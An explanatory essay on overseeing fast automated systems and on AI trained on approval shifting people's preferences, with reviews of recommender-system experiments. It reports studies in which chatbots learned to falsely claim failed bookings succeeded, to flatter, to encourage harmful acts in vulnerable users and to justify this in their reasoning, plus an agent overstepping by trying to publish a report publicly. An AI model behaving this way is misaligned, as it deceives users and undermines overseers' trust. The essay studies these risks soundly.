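An officer who approves every target without looking is still involved in every decision, so a promise of involvement can be kept even when E = 0. A promise about the number of targets per officer, or the evidence an officer must see, would make it clearer who decides. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that merely placing a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. US policy instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't specify how much is appropriate.

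### Governing a fast machine with limits

People can govern a fast machine without approving its actions, by deciding in advance what it must not do. In stock markets, trading programs can buy and sell within millionths of a second, so no one could approve each trade. But US exchanges automatically halt trading in shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. If it falls 20%, they close for the day. Regulators and exchanges had years to debate these thresholds, and the halts took effect four times in March 2020 without anyone having to make a decision during a panic.

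Even a short pause can help. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell steeply within minutes. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's systems automatically paused trading in a major futures contract for five seconds, and the contract's price then stabilised and began to recover. The pause gave other traders and programs time to place new orders, though it was too short for a person to work out what was happening.

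When a machine acts too fast for people to check, its limits have to stop it automatically. In August 2012 a faulty program at the brokerage Knight Capital sent over 4 million orders into the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the account collecting the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but that Knight had not connected the limit to any control that would block further orders. The firm relied on staff to watch the positions, and they were too slow to enforce the limit.

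Such rules restrict which options the subordinate can choose, and Aghion and Tirole mention them as one way for a boss to bring his choices closer to her own. In the earlier example, the machine decides 171 purchases each day. If the manager would agree with 95% of them, about nine go against her wishes. If one of those nine would bankrupt the company, a spending cap prevents it even if she never examines any purchases. The other eight may still go through, but she can probably accept them.

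Keeping people away from the controls is sometimes safer. Kahn describes how F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during catapult launches from an aircraft carrier, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can. The navy tells them to watch closely but stay out of the control loop. Everyone wants the plane to clear the deck, so no one's goals are in dispute during those few seconds.

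The trading limits work because a computer can measure the danger as fast as it grows, and because investors can usually wait out a 15-minute halt fairly safely, whereas a pilot can't pause a launch halfway along the deck. Limits can also change behaviour for the worse. In January 2016 China introduced market halts at falls of 5% and 7%, then dropped them within days after they closed the market early twice. Its securities regulator said investors had rushed to sell as prices approached the threshold.

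Rules set in advance also miss situations that the people who wrote them didn't foresee. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes how pilots of commercial aircraft went from steering to setting boundaries for the autopilot, but notes that systems with preset rules still depend on human judgement when conditions go beyond those rules.

### Aims that don't fit into a limit

People find it hard to set firm limits for everyday work. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, which were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting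 things and reading private information.

The group with standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve every action. Its members set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so most decisions still came back to them. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

"Ask" was a reasonable choice for most of these categories. Spending, sending and deleting each included some actions that the task required, so a ban on spending would also have blocked purchases the user wanted. The experiment shows how hard it is to separate wanted from unwanted actions by category, before knowing the details. It doesn't show that firm limits fail, since people rarely set any.

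A system could instead try to learn a person's limits from her past decisions. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) suggests that repeated approval of similar actions may indicate that an agent can safely take them alone. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115, warns against this because repeated approval may reflect fatigue. The experiment with dangerous commands supports this warning. After 50 requests, people approved about 95% of those commands, so a system that learned from their approvals would treat dangerous commands as acceptable to them.

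Salerno and colleagues also distinguish what an agent may do from what the user intended. An automatic check can help with the first if someone has described the danger. Anthropic says that when an upload to an internal drive failed, its agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the check stopped it. But such a check would not normally stop an agent from measuring a farm programme by yield per dollar instead of yield per hectare, because neither measure is dangerous.

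The Greenfields board could have specified the measure in one sentence if it had known there was a choice to make. Other aims are harder to put into a rule. A manager who wants to treat job applicants fairly could require the filter to select men and women at the same rate, but a filter that does this could still reject good applicants for having an unusual career path. She could add a rule about careers, but to notice the problem she would first have to examine some of the rejected applicants herself.

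People can revise their limits at their own pace, however fast the machine works. But their revisions depend on what they want at the time. If working with the machine has changed the manager's idea of a good applicant, she may loosen the limits that protected her original aim.

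## Why would a system trained to satisfy people change what they want?

A hiring filter could change a manager's idea of a good applicant even if nobody intended it. Suppose its developers train it to produce short lists that managers rate highly over many rounds of hiring. The filter can earn high ratings by finding the kind of applicant each manager wants, but its ratings will also rise if managers come to want the kind of applicant it finds most easily. The training rewards both because both lead to high ratings.

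Such systems are usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program varies its behaviour and the training strengthens the variations that earn more reward. A program that filters job applicants might try listing more from famous universities. Managers who see such lists every month might come to expect these applicants and rate later lists more highly. The higher ratings would then lead the training to strengthen this behaviour, although the program contains no plan to change anyone's mind.

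Some wants are easier to meet than others. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) points out that a recommender system may have more content for one taste than for another, and that people with strong tastes may click more than people with mild ones. A system rewarded for clicks over several months can therefore gain from a preference shift that makes its users easier to please.

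### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Researchers usually describe this kind of training as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system is in a situation s and takes an action a, which leads to a new situation s′ and earns a reward R(s, a, s′). Training looks for the behaviour with the highest total reward over H steps. If R stands for what a person wants, this model assumes her wants never change.

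Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop the assumption that a person's preferences stay fixed. They write the reward for a step as Rθ(s, a, s′), where action a takes the world from state s to state s′, and θ is the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. An action can now change θ as well as s, and the same person can score the same step differently depending on her state of mind. Developers therefore have to choose which state of mind to use when scoring the system's actions.

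They could score each step by the person's state of mind at the time:

Rθ₀(step 0) + Rθ₁(step 1) + Rθ₂(step 2) + …

Or they could score every step by the state of mind she started with:

Rθ₀(step 0) + Rθ₀(step 1) + Rθ₀(step 2) + …

Training a recommender system on clicks resembles the first option, because people click on what they like at that moment.

In the paper's main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so he scores the first exposure at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later exposure at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, influencing him at every one of H steps earns

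−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

Influencing Bob gives a total score of −100 over one step, 0 over two, 100 over three and 800 over ten, so it is the better choice once H is greater than 2. The exact score for leaving him alone makes little difference. If it were 10 per step, influence would still score higher from the third step, when the totals would be 100 and 30.

Calling the conversion a favour because the converted Bob is so pleased assumes that 100 points from one Bob mean as much as 100 points from the other. The original Bob could object more strongly by scoring his conversion at −10,000, but the converted Bob could then raise his own scores in return, and they could continue this indefinitely.

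Scoring by the current state of mind can even favour a change that no version of the person wants. In another of the paper's examples, a person scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Influencing her raises these scores to 25 and 20 respectively, so she prefers being left alone by 5 points in both states of mind. But over ten steps, the system gets 50 points for leaving her alone and 0 + (8 × 20) + 25 = 185 for influencing her at every step except the last.

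### Keeping people as they were

If developers score every step by the original Bob's preferences, the system loses 100 points for each exposure and scores highest by leaving him alone. But the result depends on when they ask him. If Bob already believed the conspiracy theories by then, the system would score highest by continuing to show them to him. If he later lost interest by chance, it would score higher by drawing him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob again every month wouldn't necessarily help, because he would give the same answer as long as he remained a believer.

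Something similar could happen when developers build a model of what a person approves of and then train a chatbot to score well on it. In the paper's hypothetical example, a user called Charlie endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot learns his preferences. The chatbot would then encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

Scoring by the initial preferences doesn't guarantee that those preferences survive either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but does nothing about it. A system that scores by this ambition would push him into a poet's life. He then dislikes that life and scores each step at −10, but the system ignores his new opinion.

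### Eight ways to score a changing person

Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding whose preferences count. For each rule, the table shows how a system that plans far enough ahead would treat Derek and Bob, who starts out disliking conspiracy theories.

| Rule for scoring | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|
| His preferences at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| His final preferences | Converts him | Makes him a poet |
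| His initial preferences | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| The preferences he would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| His preferences at each step, counting only the next step | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| One set of preferences that the designers choose | Depends on their choice | Depends on their choice |
| His preferences at each step, with all influence forbidden | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
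| No version of him may do worse than if the system did nothing | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Only the last two rules are sure to leave both men alone, and these rules are very cautious. Forbidding all influence means a person's preferences must develop exactly as they would have without the system. A maths tutor that taught a child to enjoy maths would break this rule.

The last rule allows some influence. A behaviour passes if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing in every state of mind they could reach. Among the behaviours that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career.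 But the two Bobs disagree about conspiracy theories, so the system has to do nothing.

These toy examples use numbers that the researchers chose, so they prove that each rule can go wrong, but not how often it would in a real product. Readers may also disagree about what counts as going wrong. Carroll and colleagues think the system shouldn't make Derek a poet, but someone who values achievement over happiness might want it to.

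### Why the scores can't say which self has authority

Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired she doesn't want nudges, but once she has exercised she is glad of them and wants more, even for the next time she is tired. Her case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's. In both cases, one action changes the person, who objects to it beforehand and approves of it afterward.

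Many people would side with Bob as he originally was, but with Diana after she was energised. A rule that looks only at the scores can't do both, because Bob and Diana have the same scores, so a rule that protects Bob would also leave Diana on the couch.

We could try to give the system more information, such as that Bob's conversion might rest on false claims, while Diana learns something true about how exercise makes her feel. But someone would first have to decide whether this difference matters, and how much, and the scores don't contain that value judgement. Carroll and colleagues reach this conclusion even when assuming that the system already knows every score in every state of mind. Real developers would have to estimate the scores from behaviour that mixes lasting preferences with moods, mistakes and false beliefs.

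They are still cautiously optimistic. People help friends through changes of career, faith and taste in ways most of us find acceptable, without a general theory of which self should decide.

### How far ahead the system plans

Converting Bob increases the system's reward only from the third step, so developers could protect him by training the system on the next step alone. The number of future steps that count towards the reward is called the *planning horizon*. A short one also prevents training from rewarding slow forms of influence, such as persuasion that takes ten steps when only two count.

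A system that plans far ahead can do better by changing what people want. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple setting in which a person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after leaving it. If she would give higher average scores in the long run after being influenced than she ever could otherwise, a system that plans far enough ahead always does best by influencing her. Influencing her lowers its score only once, while the gain repeats at every later step.

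But short horizons encourage clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click today and makes readers trust the site less tomorrow, but a system that counts only the next step never loses reward for the lost trust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. However, a longer horizon could also make it worthwhile for a system to build up addictive habits, which take time to form. In one of the paper's examples, influence is worthwhile for horizons of 6 to 15 steps but not for shorter or longer ones, so there may be no simple rule for whether to shorten or lengthen the horizon.

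Developers may not know what horizon their system has. Suppose a recommender picks each video to maximise the total time a user will spend watching in that session, and its developers regularly retrain it on the results. Although it picks one video at a time, the total depends on what the user watches afterwards, so under ideal conditions repeated retraining leads to the same behaviour as planning the whole session.

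### Penalties for moving people too far

Developers could instead let a system plan ahead but penalise it for changing people. Carroll and colleagues tested this in their 2022 study with simulated users, whose tastes drifted towards the content they expected to see. The researchers defined *safe shifts*, changes they trusted not to be harmful, and penalised the system when users' tastes departed from them. In one safe shift, users kept their original tastes. In another, their tastes changed as they would if the recommender picked items at random, which the researchers used as a rough stand-in for natural change.

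A recommender trained only on long-term engagement pushed users' tastes towards a single spot. Adding the penalties cut engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. But the chosen items' total score rose from −0.08 to 6.21 when measured by users' original tastes, and from −1.09 to 4.57 when measured by their natural tastes.

We would expect this improvement, because the researchers trained the second recommender on those same scores. The method also worked when they trained it on a model of users built only from past recommendations and clicks, which is more encouraging because real companies have that kind of data. But the researchers designed the simulation so that a recommender could do better by changing people's tastes. The simulation therefore can't show how strong that incentive is in a real feed, or whether the model of users would be accurate for real people.

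The method's main weakness is that it penalises good changes along with bad ones. Someone who discovers jazz through a recommender has moved away from both her original tastes and those she would have developed from random songs, but she may be delighted with the change.

### Preferences about preferences

Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that the only way to separate welcome changes in people's preferences from unwelcome ones is to learn their *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about their own preferences. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, may like a film but wish they didn't. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so he would welcome a recipe app that changed this. People also care how their preferences change, and would usually rather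 change them through learning than have them manipulated.

One proposal is that a recommender should predict how an item might change a user and ask for her consent before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show her what it has inferred about her, such as a love of 1970s musicals, and ask whether that fits how she sees herself.

This is close to reflective endorsement, except that the person is asked before the influence instead of after it. The converted Bob would approve if researchers told him what the system had done to him, so asking him then would make the influence look acceptable. Asking him beforehand would have protected him. Diana's case is harder because the tired Diana would also refuse the nudge, unless the system asked whether she wanted to become someone who exercises.

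Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender might also change users' meta-preferences, and then shift their ordinary preferences with their full consent. They believe meta-preferences are more stable, but nobody knows how hard they would be to change. They report no experiment with their proposal. Frequent requests for consent could easily become a formality, as permission requests often do for users of coding agents.

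Even a clearly stated meta-preference doesn't always settle who should decide. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman called Alice who tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget that and order her a burger. If the assistant refuses, it overrides what she wants now. If it obeys, her earlier instruction was useless, since she gave it for moments like this.

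### Training a chatbot on thumbs up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when developers train language models on users' approval. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on conversations rated thumbs up or thumbs down by simulated users, which were played by other language models. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of retraining.

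Much of the learned behavior was extreme flattery. In one setting, simulated users told the chatbot that they wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and gave a thumbs up if it supported them, so it learned to encourage them. In another, it learned to agree with any political opinion, however extreme. The users already held these wishes and opinions, so neither result shows a preference shift.

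A third setting comes closer to changing what people want. Simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. But the researchers had built in the incentive by giving users who went ahead a good experience, after which they rated the chatbot more highly. The researchers call this setup unrealistic.

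In the fourth setting, the chatbot's ticket-booking tool always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. The researchers then used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The lying stopped, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users who no longer wanted a ticket could still give the chatbot a good rating, even though it couldn't book one.

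In the drugs-and-theft setting, the researchers also varied how many users would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% would, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their backgrounds and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. In a talk about the study, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) describes a simulated user called Pedro, whose meth addiction was recorded in the chatbot's memory. Many chatbots now store facts about their users, which could make such targeting easier.

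Developers would struggle to notice such a problem from average scores. On standard tests of flattery and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original model. Adding safety examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. When the researchers asked a trained chatbot to reason before replying, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, which might convince a developer reading the reasoning that the chatbot meant well.

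The same problems appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, which were up to about three times as large. But no real users took part, and each conversation lasted only one or two turns. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and didn't make the behaviour much worse. The experiments show that training on approval can produce manipulation, but not that a chatbot can change a real person's wants over months.

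Williams and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, which did include real people and found that training on human ratings can make a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right. This changes what people believe rather than what they want, but it has the same cause, since people can only reward what looks good to them.

### The flattering ChatGPT update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Users complained that it had become absurdly flattering, and the company withdrew the update within days.

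According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but Willison (2025) highlights OpenAI's admission that together they weakened its main reward signal.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers felt something was slightly off, but that OpenAI released the new version because users in trials liked it. User approval had shaped the model's training and then helped justify its release. If people give high ratings to flattery, a trial that relies on their ratings won't reveal the problem.

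This happened in a real product, so it answers one of the main objections to the simulations. But it doesn't isolate the effect of user ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. It also doesn't show that anyone's preferences shifted, since people who already enjoyed praise gave higher ratings to a model that praised them.

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the formal model, that is a longer planning horizon. It should help with flattery that people grow tired of, just as it helps with clickbait. But it wouldn't protect someone like Bob, who would report being very satisfied in the long run.

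Newer models can still be very agreeable, as ChatGPT-5.5 was in Maier and colleagues' donation experiment. That experiment can't show whether training on user ratings was the cause.

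## Have recommender systems changed what people want?

Recommender systems have had more time to change people's preferences than any chatbot. YouTube had over 2.6 billion users when Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues studied it in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023). But Carroll and colleagues, who tested recommenders on simulated users in 2022, noted that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence these systems have on real people's preferences.

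Experiments on real platforms have since shown that a feed's algorithm changes what people see and can change which accounts they follow. Some have also found small changes in political opinions and feelings. There is much less evidence about what people want, partly because the data recommenders collect can't show it.

### A system that trains on its own results

A recommender predicts how a user will respond to each item it could show her, such as whether she will click on it or how long she will watch. It then shows her the items with the highest predicted response and records what she does. Developers retrain the system on these records, and the cycle repeats. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) explain that many systems also assume a user will like what people with similar behaviour or backgrounds like.

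The records depend on what the system showed. If it never shows a user any opera, she can't click on it, and the retrained system has no direct evidence that she would enjoy it. If it shows her a lot of football, she will probably click on some of it, which adds to the evidence that she likes football.

Suppose a music app shows Maya 10 jazz tracks in January, 20 in February and 40 in March, and she plays 2, 4 and 8 of them. Her jazz listening has quadrupled, but she has played a fifth of the tracks each month, so the app may have changed only the supply. If she had played 2, 6 and 16, her rate would have doubled from 20% to 40%. Even then, she might have come to like jazz more, or the app might have got better at picking jazz she already liked. To find out, researchers would have to offer her comparable random selections of jazz before and after the increase, and compare her with similar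 listeners who weren't shown extra jazz.

Click counts can also overstate how much a recommender changes behaviour. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone who is shopping for winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat. A simple count includes the visit to the hat's page as an effect of the recommender, but the shopper might have searched for a hat anyway. Earlier estimates based on such counts attributed roughly 10–30% of sites' activity and revenue to recommenders.

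A feed can change what people see, what they click on, what they believe or feel, and what they want on reflection. A change in one doesn't guarantee a change in the others. Maya could see more jazz and ignore it, or play it every evening while wishing she spent the time practising the piano. Most research on feeds measures what people see, click on, believe or feel, but it is often cited as evidence about what they want.

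### Ratings that move ratings

Some early laboratory studies did measure how much people liked things. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), by Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues, reports three experiments on how a system's predicted ratings affect people's own ratings. In two of them, participants rated television programmes immediately after watching, and the predicted ratings they were shown still influenced the ratings they gave.

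This could mean that a high prediction made the programme more enjoyable. But people often don't know whether to give something three stars or four, so the system's number may have anchored their answers. *Understanding effects of personalized vs aggregate ratings* (2016) reports that average ratings from other users had a similar effect to personalised predictions, and that showing recommendations as a list of top picks may reduce or remove the bias. These results would make sense if seeing a number influenced people's ratings more than being recommended the programme did.

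Either way, the effect biases the data the system learns from. If a system predicts that a viewer will give four stars, and the prediction persuades her to give four instead of three, the system then trains on her rating as evidence that the prediction was right.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The best-known field experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. Academics ran them with Meta, which owns both platforms, and published the first results in 2023. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports one experiment, on 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, the researchers reduced how much some of these users saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Such posts fell from about 143 of the 267 a person typically saw each day to about 92 of 255.

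The researchers detected no change in any of the eight main measures of political attitudes, which included dislike of the other party, extremity of views and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. An effect of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile.

People were also more likely to react to, comment on or share the like-minded posts they still saw. We would expect this if they already liked such posts and now had fewer to choose from.

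In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced participants' algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with feeds that showed the newest posts first. Participants spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, fewer uvincil posts. After three months, their political attitudes had not changed significantly. According to the Niskanen Center, researchers in another experiment from the same project reduced the number of reshared posts and also found no effect on attitudes.

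### Testing YouTube with automated accounts

Researchers outside a platform usually can't change its algorithm, but they can create automated accounts and record the recommendations those accounts receive. For *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues trained 100,000 such accounts by having each watch 100 videos of a particular political leaning. The first recommendation on the home page was very right-wing 65.5% of the time for accounts trained on very right-wing videos, and very left-wing 58% of the time for accounts trained on very left-wing videos.

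The accounts then followed up to 20 recommendations in a row. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), the average score of like-minded videos on the far right rose only from 0.77 to 0.79. Channels that earlier researchers had classed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic never made up more than 2.5% of recommendations, but over 32% of the accounts encountered at least one.

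These results show what YouTube offers to someone who always accepts its suggestions, but not whether that person would have watched something more extreme without them. Hosseinmardi and colleagues addressed this by giving several bots the first 60 videos from a real person's viewing history. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had chosen, while the others followed YouTube's recommendations. The bots that followed recommendations ended up watching less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person, especially when the person watched a lot of far-right content.

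Hosseinmardi and colleagues attribute the gap to the user's own preferences. But the viewing histories date from 2021 and 2022, and many of these people had presumably used YouTube for years. Someone who came to like far-right channels because YouTube recommended them in 2017 would count as having an independent preference for them in 2022. YouTube also changed its algorithm in 2019, so these audits can't show what the earlier version did. In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, Solomon Messing acknowledges a similar limitation in his own research, which had concluded that individual choices shaped what people saw more than algorithms did. That research didn't account for friend recommendations, which may have influenced those choices.

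Bots can't acquire tastes, so Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied real viewers in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a copy of YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of the experiments, participants watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage, choosing each next video from four recommendations. Some people got two recommendations from each side of the issue, and others got three from the same side as the last video and one from the other.

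The slanted version raised the share of same-side videos that people chose by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. Choosing at random would have raised it by about 12 points, because the slanted version offered more of those videos. The change in viewing is therefore no evidence that people's tastes changed. Attitudes barely changed, and the largest significant effect was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, among moderates in one experiment who had started with a conservative video. People watched for only about 23 minutes, so the experiments can't rule out larger effects over several years.

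### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The strongest evidence that a feed can change people's opinions comes from X, formerly Twitter. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure both the effect of switching the algorithm on and the effect of switching it off. The table shows each effect in percentage points, compared with people who kept their old feed.

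| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The effects of switching the algorithm on were all statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off were. The group that could switch it off was about three times as large, so the experiment would very probably have detected an equal and opposite change if there had been one. Neither switch significantly affected party loyalty or dislike of the other party.

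Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people followed explain much of this difference. The algorithm showed people more posts from political activists and far fewer from news organisations, whose share of posts fell from about 27% to 11%. Some users began to follow the conservative activists they encountered. They would still have followed these accounts if they had returned to the chronological feed, which would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

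Following an account is a choice, so it looks more like a sign of lasting preference than a click does. But the algorithm may have introduced people to activists they would always have liked. The changes in opinion seem to come from Republicans and independents, since Democrats' views hardly moved. This suggests that the algorithm mainly affected people who were already open to conservative arguments. People who had picked the chronological feed may also differ from other users, for instance in how much control they like. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but not for personality.

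*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a second experiment on X, which changed the order of posts within the algorithmic feed. The researchers recruited 1,256 people during the 2024 US election campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. It left the feed unchanged for three days, then for a week moved these posts down the feed for some people and added more of them for others.

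People who saw fewer such posts ended up about 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, while people who saw more ended up about 2.5 degrees cooler. The researchers compare each change to roughly three years of the long-term trend in hostility between American parties. Changes in anger and sadness appeared while people were scrolling but not in the survey afterwards, so they were probably short-lived. About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so most couldn't have endorsed or rejected the influence.

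### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments' results differ partly because they changed different things. Cutting like-minded posts on Facebook also removed holiday photos from friends with similar politics, and only about 7% of what the typical user saw was political. The second experiment on X targeted hostile posts directly. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain thinks this explains why it had an effect when changing the mix of political views people see often hasn't, but warns that feelings are unusually strong during an election.

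The results are also closer than they appear. Switching on X's algorithm moved an overall index of political opinions by 0.12 standard deviations, which is about the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out on Facebook.

Prior use may also matter. Nearly everyone in the Facebook experiments had already used its algorithm, so removing it might not have revealed the effects it had already had on them. The results from X support this explanation. However, Nyhan and colleagues found no difference between new and long-time Facebook users. If years of use had made people's attitudes harder to change, we might expect newer users to respond more.

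Longer experiments would help, but they may not find bigger effects. In a six-month experiment around the 2024 US election, new ranking algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X reduced hostility between the parties by only 0.03 standard deviations.

Experiments that compare individual users cannot measure effects on a whole platform. If an algorithm rewards angry posts, politicians and journalists may write more of them, and users in both groups of an experiment will see those posts. Comparing the two groups will then miss the change, however large it is. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) explores platform-wide effects with a mathematical model, simulations and interactive experiments in which rankings changed in response to the activity of hundreds of people. Its findings suggest that small individual effects could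 build on each other, though a few hundred people in an experiment are very different from a platform with its own celebrities, advertisers and news.

Which outcome a study measured matters most for the question of who sets the goals. Most of these studies measured political attitudes, which are hard to change during an election and often aren't goals. A person's opinion of Ukraine's president, for example, is an evaluation of someone else. X users' ranking of policy priorities comes closer to a goal, since it concerns what people want their government to work on. Switching on the algorithm moved a combined measure of these priorities by 0.11 standard deviations in the conservative direction. This is evidence of a small shift in preferences, but nobody tested whether participants endorsed it on reflection.

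### What people click on and what they say they want

A recommender can also serve people badly without changing them, if what they click on differs from what they want. In 2025 Smitha Milli and colleagues reported an experiment in which Twitter users rated posts from their algorithmic and chronological feeds. The algorithm, which favoured posts likely to get a response, showed people more anger and hostility towards the other political side. Users didn't prefer the political posts it selected. When the researchers ranked posts by what users said they wanted, hostility fell, but people may also have seen more posts that agreed with them.

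One reply is that people misreport their wants. A viewer may be embarrassed to like celebrity gossip and tell a researcher that she prefers documentaries. Franklin and colleagues acknowledge that answers can be dishonest and can depend on how a question is phrased. They also report that many companies stopped using people's ratings because the ratings predicted behaviour less well. But that is a poor reason to ignore ratings if we want to know whether people's behaviour matches what they want. A rating that fails to predict the next click might be dishonest, or might come from someone who keeps clicking on things she regrets.

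Suppose someone watches videos for an hour each evening but says she would rather watch for ten minutes. She may want the hour, or she may want ten minutes and find it hard to stop. Observing her for longer won't show which is true. Franklin and colleagues cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that observation alone can't reveal both what someone wants and how rationally she pursues it. Telling the two possibilities apart also requires an assumption about what counts as a mistake.

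People's efforts to restrain themselves are better evidence than surveys. In 2022 Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song reported an experiment that let people limit their own future screen time. Participants' use fell substantially, which is hard to explain if they only wanted to impress a researcher. The researchers also paid some participants to use social media less for a limited period, and their use stayed lower after the payments stopped. This suggests that using social media makes people want to use it more later.

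This is some of the clearest evidence that these products change what people want, although what changes is their desire for the product itself. The evidence also doesn't separate the recommender's effect from the effects of messages, notifications and friends' posts. Setting limits on use doesn't necessarily show that a person's truer self wants less. Franklin and colleagues argue that a weak meta-preference, meaning a preference about one's own preferences, shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

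### Choosing among existing wants

So far, the evidence that people select what they already wanted is much stronger than the evidence that recommenders have greatly changed their goals. Viewers chose more partisan videos roughly in line with what was on offer, Facebook users sought out like-minded posts when these became scarcer, and X's algorithm seems to have persuaded mainly users who already leaned towards the views it promoted. This evidence is weakest for people who grew up with recommenders, because nobody has a record of what they would have wanted without them. We can also conclude little from it about TikTok, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes as almost purely driven by its algorithm.

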